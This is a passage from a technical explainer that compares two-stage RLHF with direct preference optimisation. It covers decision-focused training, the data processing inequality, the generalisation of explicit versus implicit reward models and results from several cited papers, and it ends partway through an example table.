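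Estimate-then-optimise estimates θ by subtracting the observed extra cost from the reading x for each past trip and averaging the results. Every trip contributes, including those in very heavy or very light traffic, when the right choice was obvious. Training for the decision picks the threshold that would have given the lowest total cost on past trips. Moving the threshold changes that total only when it passes a trip's reading, so trips with readings far from the threshold do little to locate it. With n trips, regret shrinks as 1/n for the first method and roughly as 1/n^(2/3) for the second, so eight times as much data cuts the first method's regret to an eighth and the second's to about a quarter.

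Hu, Kallus and Mao prove a more general version for linear costs. It depends on how often the best option is only slightly better than the next best. If the probability of a gap smaller than δ shrinks in proportion to δ^α, the guaranteed rates are

estimate-then-optimise: n^(−(1+α)/2)

training for the decision: n^(−(1+α)/(2+α))

In the bridge example, α is 1. If near-ties can be arbitrarily common, α is 0 and both rates are 1/√n. Estimate-then-optimise gains more when the decisions are usually clearer, because it can use information from the clear cases to decide the close ones.

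This advantage depends on knowing how the cases are related. In the bridge example, a trip in heavy traffic helps locate the threshold only because we know the extra cost rises by exactly one unit for each unit of x. If the true relationship is curved, a reward model that fits the heavy-traffic trips well may put the threshold in the wrong place, while training for the decision can still find the best threshold.

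Hu, Kallus and Mao saw both effects in a simulation with 40 roads whose costs were fifth-degree polynomials of five variables. Estimate-then-optimise did better than SPO+ when the model had the correct polynomial terms and worse when the model was linear, although the SPO+ routes could still be poor in the linear case. With a flexible kernel model, which can approximate almost any smooth function, estimate-then-optimise did nearly as well as with the correct terms, and SPO+ did worse. A developer who suspects that a cost model is too simple can therefore try a more flexible one before abandoning accurate prediction as the goal.

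SPO+ is motivated by cases where the model class is wrong, but the proof that it leads to the best decisions assumes a correct one, as Hu, Kallus and Mao point out. When the model class is correct, they would expect estimate-then-optimise to do better. In *Addressing Misspecification in Contextual Optimization*, Bennouna, Amin and Zhang (2024) propose another substitute loss that stays aligned with decision quality when the model class is wrong.

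The pattern also holds for nonlinear problems, such as deciding how many newspapers to stock when demand is uncertain. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three methods. The first fits a model of demand by maximum likelihood and then chooses the best stock level. The second chooses the model whose recommended stock level would have done best on past data. The third picks the stock level that would have done best on past data, without using a model.

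With enough data and a correct model class, the first method has the lowest regret and the third has the highest. The order reverses when the model class is wrong. When it is correct, all three regrets shrink as 1/n, so the methods differ only by a constant factor. The first method does best in that case because regret near the optimum is roughly proportional to the squared error in the model's parameters, and with plenty of data, no standard estimator of those parameters is more precise than maximum likelihood.

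These results don't carry over exactly to RLHF and DPO. The driver observes actual costs, which contain much more information than comparisons. Although DPO is the direct method, its loss trains the policy to predict people's choices, not to give answers that they would score highly. In this respect, DPO with a weak policy resembles estimate-then-optimise with a wrong cost model. RLHF's second stage, by contrast, trained the weak policy for the quality of its decisions, which is why that policy avoided the fallen tree.

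### What a wrong reward class costs

A simple reward model that isn't quite right can still be worth using if data are scarce. Nika and colleagues consider a case where no weighted sum of the features equals the true reward, but one comes within ε of it for every prompt and answer. RLHF's bound then grows by 2ε, and more comparisons can't reduce this added term. DPO can avoid it by lowering β as the data increase, provided its policy class can still get close to the best policy.

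If ε is 0.05 in the earlier case, with 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, RLHF's bound is 0.1 + √(100/n) and DPO's is √(10,000/n), counting only the estimation error and the 2ε. With 100,000 comparisons, RLHF's bound is 0.13 and DPO's is 0.32, so the slightly wrong reward model is a much better choice. The two bounds cross at 810,000 comparisons. With 10 million, RLHF's bound is still 0.10, while DPO's is 0.03.

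For both comparisons and costs, estimating a reward or cost function first saves data when two conditions hold. The function is simpler than the policy or links cases where the best choice is clear to cases where it is close, and the chosen model class contains the function or a good enough approximation of it. If the class leaves out something that affects decisions, more data won't remove the resulting error. A cost model or policy that is too simple to be accurate does better when its training penalises bad decisions instead of bad predictions.

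## Why does two-stage learning often work better if it can only lose information?

A reward model with fewer features than the policy can reduce the amount of data needed. But developers usually build both from the same kind of network and train them on the same comparisons, which makes it hard to see how the reward model could help.

Suppose ten people compare two summaries of an article and seven of them prefer the first. A reward model fitted to their votes can score a thousand other summaries, but the scores contain no more human judgement than the ten votes did. This is an instance of the *data processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory. If P stands for people's preferences, D for the comparisons and r̂ for the reward model, then

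I(P; r̂) ≤ I(P; D)

where I(A; B), the *mutual information*, measures how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A. The same limit applies to anything developers go on to make with the reward model, including labels for new answers and a policy that learns from those labels. Both methods start from the same language model, so its prior knowledge of human preferences doesn't favour either of them.

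Yet two-stage learning usually works better, and Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons that show this. They doubt that the standard arguments for reinforcement learning explain the result. One argument is that a learner that acts for itself can practise recovering from its mistakes, but a language model can't normally delete a word it has written. Another is that reward functions may be simpler than policies, but developers often use reward models at least as large as the policy.

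The inequality leaves room for an explanation because it ignores how much computation it takes to use information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher, which in the theorem's sense contain plenty of information about the enemy's plans, though nobody can use it without decrypting them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games by playing against itself. Its only inputs were the rules and a short learning algorithm, so by the classical measures it learned almost nothing. One method can therefore get more use out of the same comparisons than another, but this doesn't explain why the method with a reward model should get more.

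### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues looked for the cause in an experiment that removed most of the usual differences between the methods. They fine-tuned openly available Pythia language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on example summaries of Reddit posts. They then used DPO to train a policy from each fine-tuned model on about 93,000 human comparisons. They also trained a reward model from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons, changing only the last layer of the network.

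For the second stage, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and paired the top one with the bottom one. They then trained the policy on these new pairs with the same DPO loss and settings. They call this online DPO, although they drew all the summaries in one batch instead of drawing new ones as the policy changed. It is a two-stage method because the labels come from a reward model.

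GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts. Starting from the fine-tuned model, training on the reward model's pairs gave a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than training on the human comparisons for the same number of steps. The reward model could also improve a policy already trained with DPO, and this worked better than a second pass over the human comparisons. To check that the policies weren't just exploiting GPT-4o's biases, Swamy and colleagues also scored them on how well they fitted the human comparisons while staying close to the reference policy. Online DPO still scored higher.

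### Explanations that fall short

Feedback may be most useful on the answers a policy currently gives, since those are the ones training has to change. Swamy and colleagues reply that the feedback in two-stage learning comes from a reward model trained only on the old comparisons. With enough computing power, one could calculate the best policy for that reward model without sampling any answers. Sampling is therefore unnecessary in principle, but it might still help an ordinary training run.

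Another possibility is that DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference, because its loss ignores answers outside the compared pairs. But when Song and colleagues added a KL penalty on the policy's own answers, it closed only part of the gap. SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference policy, also does well on several benchmarks. Swamy and colleagues add that they used the same regulariser for both methods, but the methods had different training pairs, so the regulariser acted on different answers, which weakens this evidence.

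Online training might also make optimisation easier. Extra digits can make a sudoku easier to solve even when the original digits already determine the solution, and redundant labels might help a policy in the same way. Swamy and colleagues tested this by having the reward model label summaries of additional posts, which nearly tripled the training set. The extra labels barely changed the win rate, although the first batch might already have provided most of the benefit.

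Reward models might also make better use of varied data. In a maze, a reward model can learn a lot from people's preference for routes that reach the exit over routes that don't, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell. To remove this advantage, Swamy and colleagues replaced the human data with pairs of summaries from the fine-tuned model alone, labelled by GPT-4o. A reward model trained on this narrow data could still improve the DPO policy.

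But the same experiment gives some support to the idea that fresh answers matter. Starting from the fine-tuned model, online DPO did only about as well as ordinary DPO once ordinary DPO was also learning from the model's own summaries. So some of online DPO's advantage in the main experiment may have come from which summaries were in the pairs, and not from the reward model.

Finally, two-stage learning might work better because reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with the implicit reward of a DPO policy, and with a version of that implicit reward without the reference policy. The ordinary reward model was best at choosing among new summaries in best-of-N sampling, and DPO's implicit reward was worst. But the three ranked in the same order on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind. Since the ordinary reward model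 was already more accurate on familiar answers, better generalisation to unfamiliar ones can't fully explain its advantage.

### A simple reward narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues' explanation relies on the *generation–verification gap*, the idea that recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. For example, it is quick to check whether a proposed route visits every town on a map once and returns to the start, but finding such a route, called a Hamiltonian cycle, may take an enormous search.

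Researchers use the term in several ways. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates this computational gap from a factual one, such as the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measures the gap in creative writing by testing whether a model can select better answers than it writes in a single attempt. The gap was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. Swamy and colleagues use the term to mean that the reward function is simpler than the policy that maximizes it.

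On their account, the first stage finds a simple reward function that fits the comparisons, and the second finds the best policy for that function. The two stages therefore search only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all the policies its network can represent.

Suppose a policy consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are about a million possible policies, but only 100 of them are best for some simple reward. In many learning problems, the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14 and that of 100 is about 4.6, so searching only those 100 would need about a third as many comparisons. This only works if the best policy is among the 100. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, two-stage learning returns the policy in the smaller set that best fits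 the comparisons.

This account still needs a reason why the first stage finds a simple reward. In this experiment, the reward model can represent about as many functions as the policy can, so neither has the advantage of fewer candidates. Swamy and colleagues point to the tendency of large neural networks to learn simple functions when those fit the data, a tendency that several theories try to explain. A reward model can benefit from this tendency if the reward is simple. A policy benefits less because it also has to capture how answers are likely to continue, as with the openings "Thanks" and "Well". Finding the best policy for a reward takes a hard planning calculation, and a network that learns the policy directly has to learn the result of that calculation from the comparisons.

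Some theory supports this. In Shi and colleagues' sparse-reward task, a reward model provably needs less data. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on robots that choose among proposed actions, cites a proof that a learned verifier's error can shrink as 1/n when an imitator's loss shrinks only as 1/√n. The imitator learns more slowly because the experts it copies solve the same task in different ways. But the verifier learns from recorded rewards, which the imitator doesn't use, so the two don't start from the same information.

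Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) object in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a policy can learn to rank answers without learning to generate good ones. In their experiment, a model's implicit reward distinguished correct Hamiltonian cycles from incorrect ones almost perfectly, but the model never generated a correct one. If they are right, the need to learn generation doesn't explain why DPO's implicit rewards are less accurate than separately trained reward models. But a good policy may still be harder to learn than a good reward, and labels from a more accurate reward model may improve a policy regardless of why that model is more accurate.

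### Does the advantage shrink with the gap?

Swamy and colleagues first checked that judging summaries is a fairly simple task. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

They then looked for tasks where generating should be no harder than judging. In one, the models had to summarise each post in two words, with a limit of 5 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 53. With so little to write, learning to produce a good summary should be about as easy as learning to recognise one. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs and judged the results. Online DPO improved the DPO policy's win rate by at most about one percentage point.

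In the other experiment, they kept the summaries long but made the reward complicated. They labelled and judged summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A perfect reward model would need the reference for every post, and a policy that had the references could simply output them. Online DPO brought no improvement. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

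The advantage shrank in both tests, as Swamy and colleagues had predicted. But shortening the summaries also leaves less room for a policy's own answers to differ from those it was trained on, so we would also expect the advantage to shrink if it came from fresh answers. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model wasn't given the reference summaries, so it may have predicted the scores badly, and bad labels wouldn't help a policy under any of these explanations.

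### Does it matter when the answers are sampled?

An earlier comparison at Google DeepMind had suggested that fresh answers were the reason. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used four data sets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general conversation. They relabelled all the comparisons using a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges. The offline policies learned directly from these comparisons. For the online policies, a smaller preference model learned from the same comparisons and then labelled new answers throughout training. Both kinds of policy had 770 million parameters and used the same loss, IPO, which is related to DPO's.

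The online policies reached higher win rates on all four data sets, and they generally did better at the same divergence from the starting policy. Tang and colleagues then saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. Shuffling them slightly did no harm, but in random order the new policy did little better than the ordinary offline ones, except on the conversation data. The shuffled pairs contained all the preference model's labels, so the labels alone weren't enough to match the online policy.

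Better answers weren't enough either. Training on pairs written entirely by a fully trained online policy improved the starting policy only slightly. Training helped more when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy, even though that policy wrote worse answers.

This fits Swamy and colleagues' finding that a single batch can be enough, since their batch came from the policy they were about to train. Tang and colleagues' shuffled data mixed answers from every stage of a long run, so a policy at the start of training saw many answers it would rarely have given.

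Tang and colleagues also found that being good at ranking answers didn't make a policy good at writing them. The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly and the online policies did no better than chance, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Offline training lowered the probability of the winning answers and lowered that of the losing answers even more, so probability moved to answers outside the pairs, some of which may be bad. A reward model can detect those bad answers when it scores what the policy generates, which may be one way that fresh answers make better use of the old comparisons. When Tang and colleagues used a loss that only makes winning answers more likely, shuffled data worked about as well as online training.

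A later paper, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested fresh sampling separately from the choice between direct and two-stage learning. Its instruction-following experiments used one existing reward model to label all the answers, and varied only how often the copy of the policy that wrote the answers was updated. The table shows the win rate of the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge, and its accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems. For mathematics, a program checked answers during training, so there was no learned reward model.

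| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| DPO, all answers from the starting model | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, answering model updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| DPO, answering model updated every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |

With the reward model held fixed, fresh answers made a large difference to instruction following, and updating every ten steps was nearly as good as updating every step. But that reward model came from outside the experiment, so each new label could add information that the policy's training data didn't contain.

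*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation in which each round of training produces a policy whose answers are more informative to compare. To reach an error of ε, online DPO needs a number of comparisons that grows as log(1/ε), while methods limited to the starting policy's answers can need a number that grows as 1/ε². For an error of 0.01, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000. The proof assumes that true preferences label every new pair. These labels add new information, so the result doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, but it also doesn't carry over directly to a reward model trained on the old comparisons.

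Training on fresh answers can also hurt performance if the labeller is poor. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on labels from a weaker one. On a set of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, the model scored 55.1 when it learned from its own fresh answers and 61.3 when it learned from fixed pairs. The paper attributes the gap to the fixed pairs being more like the weak labeller's training data.

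### Would more data close the gap?

If a reward model helps only by saving data, its advantage should disappear once there are enough comparisons to determine the policy directly. Swamy and colleagues accept this prediction, but when they varied the number of comparisons, the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points. They suggest that even the full data set was far too small to determine a good policy.

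We would also expect a persistent gap if the policy network is too weak, as in the example of the car and the fallen tree. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case where DPO lowers the expected reward even with unlimited comparisons, while two-stage learning with an accurate reward model would raise it. Swamy and colleagues built both models from the same network, but that doesn't guarantee the policy could represent its target.

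*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* reports that fitting the DPO objective well takes a larger model, and attributes inefficient learning to large vocabularies with many rare tokens. If capacity is the problem, bigger policies should narrow the gap. Tang and colleagues found that it narrowed slowly as they scaled up their policies. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to judge computer code, the lead of an online reinforcement learning method over offline DPO also fell, from 23.27 points with 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 with 14 billion.

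## Which ranks unfamiliar answers better, an explicit reward model or an implicit one?

Swamy and colleagues found that an explicit reward model was better at choosing among new summaries than the implicit reward of a DPO policy, even though both had learned from the same comparisons. Other researchers have studied this difference directly by training an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the same language model on the same comparisons, then measuring the *ranking accuracy* of both on held-out pairs of answers. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, so guessing gets 50%.

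The DPO policy doesn't write anything in this test. It only scores the answers, using its implicit reward β log(π/π_ref).

### Comparisons from other sources

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), Lin, Seto and colleagues ran this test on three language models with roughly 2 or 7 billion parameters: Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each on one of three sets of comparisons. HH-RLHF contains human judgments of a chatbot's answers, Arena contains human votes between pairs of chatbots, and UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's judgments of answers from several models. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from its own training set, on the other two sets, and on three more: Nectar (chat answers ranked by GPT-4), WebGPT (answers written with the help of a web browser) and a set of summaries.

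These are three of their five shifted settings, one for each training set. The other two, which they ran only on Gemma-2B, each change only one thing. In one, the prompts are of the same kind as in training but the answers come from different models. In the other, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts rank summaries of news articles.

Both kinds of model fitted the training data about equally well. The explicit model was more accurate in 52.4% of the experiments on held-out pairs from the same source, but in 95.2% on unfamiliar data. Over the five shifted settings, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. Even an implicit reward that did better on familiar pairs could do worse on unfamiliar ones. With Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward ranked 75.3% of familiar pairs correctly, against 71.7% for the explicit model, but only 66.3%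 of unfamiliar pairs, against 68.3%.

The 95.2% figure seems to count averages over several data sets, since results on single data sets were more mixed. With Gemma-2B, the implicit reward was slightly ahead in 4 of the 15 combinations of a training set and an unfamiliar test set. It lost by the most, about 5 points each time, when Lin and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar or Arena, and when they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on WebGPT.

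### How one comparison changes other scores

The reason for the gap isn't obvious, because both models start from the same network and minimise the same Bradley–Terry loss. They differ only in how they compute the score, and Razin and colleagues trace the gap to that difference.

As a language model processes text, it turns everything up to the current point into a long list of numbers called a *hidden representation*. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The model's last layer turns the representation into a probability for each possible next token, using a separate list of weights for every token in the vocabulary. An explicit reward model replaces that layer with a single list of weights, u, and applies it to the representation h(x, y) of the prompt and the whole answer:

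r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It is large when the lists are similar and negative when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose we train on one comparison, in which y_w beat y_l, and adjust only the last layer. The score of some other answer y′ to a prompt x′ then changes by

Δr(x′, y′) = ηg · ⟨h(x′, y′), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)⟩

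where η is the size of the training step and g is the same weight as in DPO, which is larger for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The words of the answers appear in this formula only through their representations. If the preferred answer was "yes" and the other was "no", then "sure" gains and "never" loses, provided that "sure" has a representation more like that of "yes" and "never" has one more like that of "no". The model doesn't need to have seen either word in training.

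For an implicit reward, the change is approximately

Δr(x′, y′) ≈ ηgβ² · [ S(y_w) − S(y_l) ], with S(y) = Σ ρ · ⟨h′, h⟩

The sum runs over every way of picking one position in y′ and one position in y. The lists h′ and h represent the text before those positions. The new ingredient is the coefficient ρ, which depends on the tokens themselves. Let a be the token at the chosen position in y′ and b the token at the chosen position in y, and let p and q be the model's probabilities for the next token at those two positions. Then

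ρ = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − q(a) − p(b) + Σ p(w)q(w)

where the last sum is over all tokens w.

Suppose the model would write "sure" 40% of the time and "certainly" 40% of the time at some position, with the rest spread thinly over other words. If the preferred and new answers both have "sure" there, ρ is about 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52, and this term raises the new answer's score. If the new answer has "certainly" instead, ρ is about −0.48, and the term lowers its score. This term, which the explicit model doesn't have, can therefore move the scores of two answers that mean the same thing in opposite directions, and this is most likely when their words are natural substitutes for each other.

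### A theorem about unseen tokens

The effect is easiest to see when every answer is a single token. Suppose the model answers a question with "yes" 30% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and we train it on a comparison that "yes" won. The scores of "yes", "no" and every other word change in the proportions 0.9, −1.1 and −0.1. "Sure" and "never" both drop by the same small amount, so the comparison doesn't change which of them the model ranks higher.

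Razin and colleagues prove that this continues throughout training. All implicit rewards start at zero, and the scores of any two tokens that never appear in the training answers stay tied. A tie counts as half right, so the accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50%. The explicit model can do better. Once it has trained for long enough, it correctly ranks at least the new pairs that u* ranks correctly, where u* is the list of weights that separates the preferred training answers from the rejected ones by the widest margin. This guarantee may be weak if the representations are badly organised.

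The theorem makes three restrictive assumptions: the representations stay fixed while only the last layer learns, the training answers are one token long, and both models can fit the training set perfectly. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and share most of their common words with the training data, so training nearly always gives an implicit reward some information about a new answer. An earlier result by Im and Li, which Razin and colleagues cite, also limits what we can conclude, because it shows that under similar conditions implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the possible answers stay the same.

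### Paraphrased answers

The experiments drop the first two assumptions and train every layer. In the simplest experiment, each prompt contains a statement and a question about whether the model agrees. Razin and colleagues wrote four agreeing answers, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no". Agreement was always the preferred answer. They trained four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts, then tested them on paraphrased answers such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

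Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly, including on new prompts. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked them correctly every time, while the implicit models did so about 2% of the time.

An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned something that favored the wrong answers. The choice of phrases may have contributed, because only disagreeing answers began with "My" in training, but the paraphrased agreeing answers also begin with "My". A model that relied on the first word would rank these pairs backwards. That would still be reliance on particular tokens, but it is an extreme example because the models were trained on only eight short answers. Ordinary paraphrases reduce accuracy much less.

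### New wording and new subjects

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They trained them on either 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback or 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. In some tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test answers or translated them into French or Spanish, which changed the wording but not the subject. Other tests changed the subject, for example from chat to code, and two of these came from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. The table shows average ranking accuracy.

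| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Same pairs, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Same pairs, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
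| Mathematics | RewardMATH, held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics | Code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit models did better whenever the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. They also did better on held-out chat pairs from the same source as the training data. Razin and colleagues explain this by noting that held-out answers resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words, so even this ordinary test involves a mild change of wording.

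When the subject changed, the implicit rewards did about as well as the explicit ones or better. With models trained on chat, they were 22 points ahead on the RewardBench mathematics problems, which were a new subject for those models. But they were 47 points behind on the same problems, at roughly the level of guessing, when the models had been trained on RewardMATH and the subject was familiar but the format was new.

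The formula explains the failures on new wording but not why implicit rewards should be better on a new subject, a question Razin and colleagues leave open. An implicit model can also match an explicit one when both do poorly. After training on mathematics, both kinds of model ranked chat answers no better than chance.

Paraphrasing hurt the implicit rewards more than translation did, although a French answer shares fewer words with the training data than an English paraphrase does. This may be because ρ is strongly negative only for words that could have appeared in the same place, as an English synonym could. A French word is very improbable in the middle of an English sentence, so training on English answers would barely change its score.

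### Ranking answers without being able to write them

Razin and colleagues used the Hamiltonian cycle experiment mentioned earlier to test whether implicit rewards rank badly because their policies also have to learn to generate good answers. Each prompt described a network of 10 points with links between some of them. The preferred answer listed the points in an order that formed a valid cycle, and the rejected answer in an order that didn't. They trained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on 1,000 such pairs.

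On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked answers correctly 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. Yet the policy behind the implicit reward never wrote a correct cycle, even for the networks it had trained on.

This is possible because an implicit reward measures how far an answer's probability has moved from its value under the reference model, not how high it is. Suppose the reference model writes a correct cycle once in a million attempts. If training multiplies the odds of every correct cycle against every incorrect one by e ≈ 2.7, each correct cycle scores β higher than each incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect. But the policy writes a correct cycle fewer than three times in a million attempts. In general, an implicit reward can score all correct answers above all incorrect ones by a margin of δ while the probability of a correct answer grows by a factor of at most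 exp(δ/β).

The experiment covers one artificial task, but it is enough to show that poor generation doesn't have to come with poor ranking.

### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Lin and colleagues found that implicit reward models do worse when the data change, while Razin and colleagues found that this depends on the kind of change. Differences in what changed explain most of the disagreement. The main tests by Lin and colleagues stay within chat, question answering and summaries, and their new prompts come with answers from other models in other styles, so changes in wording probably matter a good deal. When the prompts stayed similar and only the source of the answers changed, the explicit model did better, as the theory predicts.

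One direct conflict remains. Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma-2B on the reasoning part of RewardBench. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 83.0% and the implicit one 71.7%. Razin and colleagues also trained on data from UltraFeedback, but found that the implicit model did better on RewardBench's mathematics and code.

The amount of training data could explain this. Razin and colleagues used 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, while Lin and colleagues used about 100,000. The implicit rewards scored similarly on reasoning in both papers (72% to 83%), while the explicit models ranged from 51% to 83%. An explicit model may need many comparisons before its single list of weights picks out something like general quality rather than the features of a good chat answer. Lin and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. The implicit reward was ahead on reasoning by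 73.6% to 62.0% after training on Arena's 22,000 comparisons, but the explicit model was ahead by 70.3% to 65.0% after training on HH-RLHF's 115,000.

More data would also help explain why Lin and colleagues found no consistent gap on familiar answers, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on chat. A larger training set covers more ways of phrasing a good answer, so fewer test answers depend on words the model has rarely seen. But the three training sets differ in content as well as size, and neither paper varied only the amount of data.

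### Evidence from 2026

People's true preferences are unknown, so a test on human data can't show whether a model has learned how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) avoided this problem by replacing the human judges with a separate reward model, so they knew the exact probability that the judge would prefer each answer. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from the same Pythia models on the same data. The explicit model's predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones, and it ranked newly generated answers more accurately.

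The first of these results is about more than ranking accuracy. A model that predicts a 99% preference when the true figure is 60% still ranks the pair correctly. But RLHF uses the size of the reward difference, so that error would push the policy much too far towards one answer.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models can rank answers by what a particular user wants. Each of their 1,097 tasks has four answers in different styles and prompts that each make a different answer the best one. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits a prompt that asks for precision, and a chatty explanation suits one about a workshop for teenagers. The 24 reward models they tested included an explicit and an implicit one built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The explicit one ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the implicit one 55.4%. The explicit one picked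 the best of all four answers 39.3% of the time and the implicit one 31.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhou and Li used existing versions of both models, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. The best of the 24, which was explicit, ranked only 70.0% of pairs correctly.

### Is the difference due to the reward or the architecture?

Both models in these tests learn a reward function and differ only in the formula for the score. The gap between them comes from this difference in architecture, so it doesn't measure how useful it is to learn a utility function.

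Razin and colleagues tested which part of the architecture matters. Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward didn't close the gap, and neither did applying the explicit model's weights to the average of all the token representations instead of the last one. They also tested a third design, in which they ask the language model whether an answer to a question is correct and use the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward. After training on chat, this design scored 71.4% on familiar pairs, 66.6% on new wording and 61.6% on new subjects. On the same three sets, the ordinary explicit models scored 75.2%, 66.5% and 62.1%, and the implicit ones 64.6%, 60.2% and 72.0%.

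The third design therefore behaves like an explicit reward model, even though it keeps the language model's usual output layer. This means an extra layer for scores can't explain the difference between explicit and implicit rewards. The implicit reward differs because its score is computed from the probabilities of the answer's own words.

Even that may be partly due to training. An implicit reward for a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' contributions. DPO's loss depends only on that sum, which means that many ways of dividing it among the tokens fit the data equally well. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, show that this matters when the reward is used to locate the first mistake in mathematical reasoning. They kept the log-ratio form but trained the average score over the tokens so far to predict, at every point, whether the final answer would be correct.

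They then tested the rewards on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in solutions formatted differently from the training data. With Qwen3-0.6B, their reward had an average F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, of 39.1, compared with 27.8 for a DPO reward and 38.2 for an explicit model. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the scores were closer, at 45.6 for their reward, 42.4 for DPO and 45.3 for the explicit model. Gao and colleagues conclude that there is nothing inherently wrong with the log-ratio form. However, their method needs to know which final answers are correct, and finding a faulty step is a different task from ranking two complete answers.

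The choice of loss also affects ordinary ranking. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compares several variants of DPO on both familiar data and data sets they hadn't trained on. DPO+SFT and DPOP lost more ranking accuracy than the other variants.

A developer who only wants to rank answers can choose any of these designs. DPO doesn't allow that choice, because its scores have to be the log-probabilities of a policy that can also write answers. Training a policy directly may therefore lead to poorer ranking under new wording, even though the policy has learned a reward. Razin and colleagues suggest that the same reliance on particular tokens may be one reason DPO policies often do worse than those trained with RLHF.

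## How do policies trained each way behave on unfamiliar inputs?

In the ranking tests, the models only scored answers written by others. A deployed policy writes its own, so if training has made it overrate a bad answer, users will start to see that answer. This can happen even on an ordinary prompt if nobody compared the bad answer with anything during training.

### Answers that nobody compared

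Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: A is good, B is mediocre and C is nonsense. The reference policy gives A and B 49% of the time each and C 2% of the time. People have compared only A with B, and 73% of them preferred A, so the Bradley–Terry model puts A's reward 1 above B's. At β = 1, a DPO policy fits these comparisons as well as possible if it gives A about 2.7 times as often as B. Both of these policies do:

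| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
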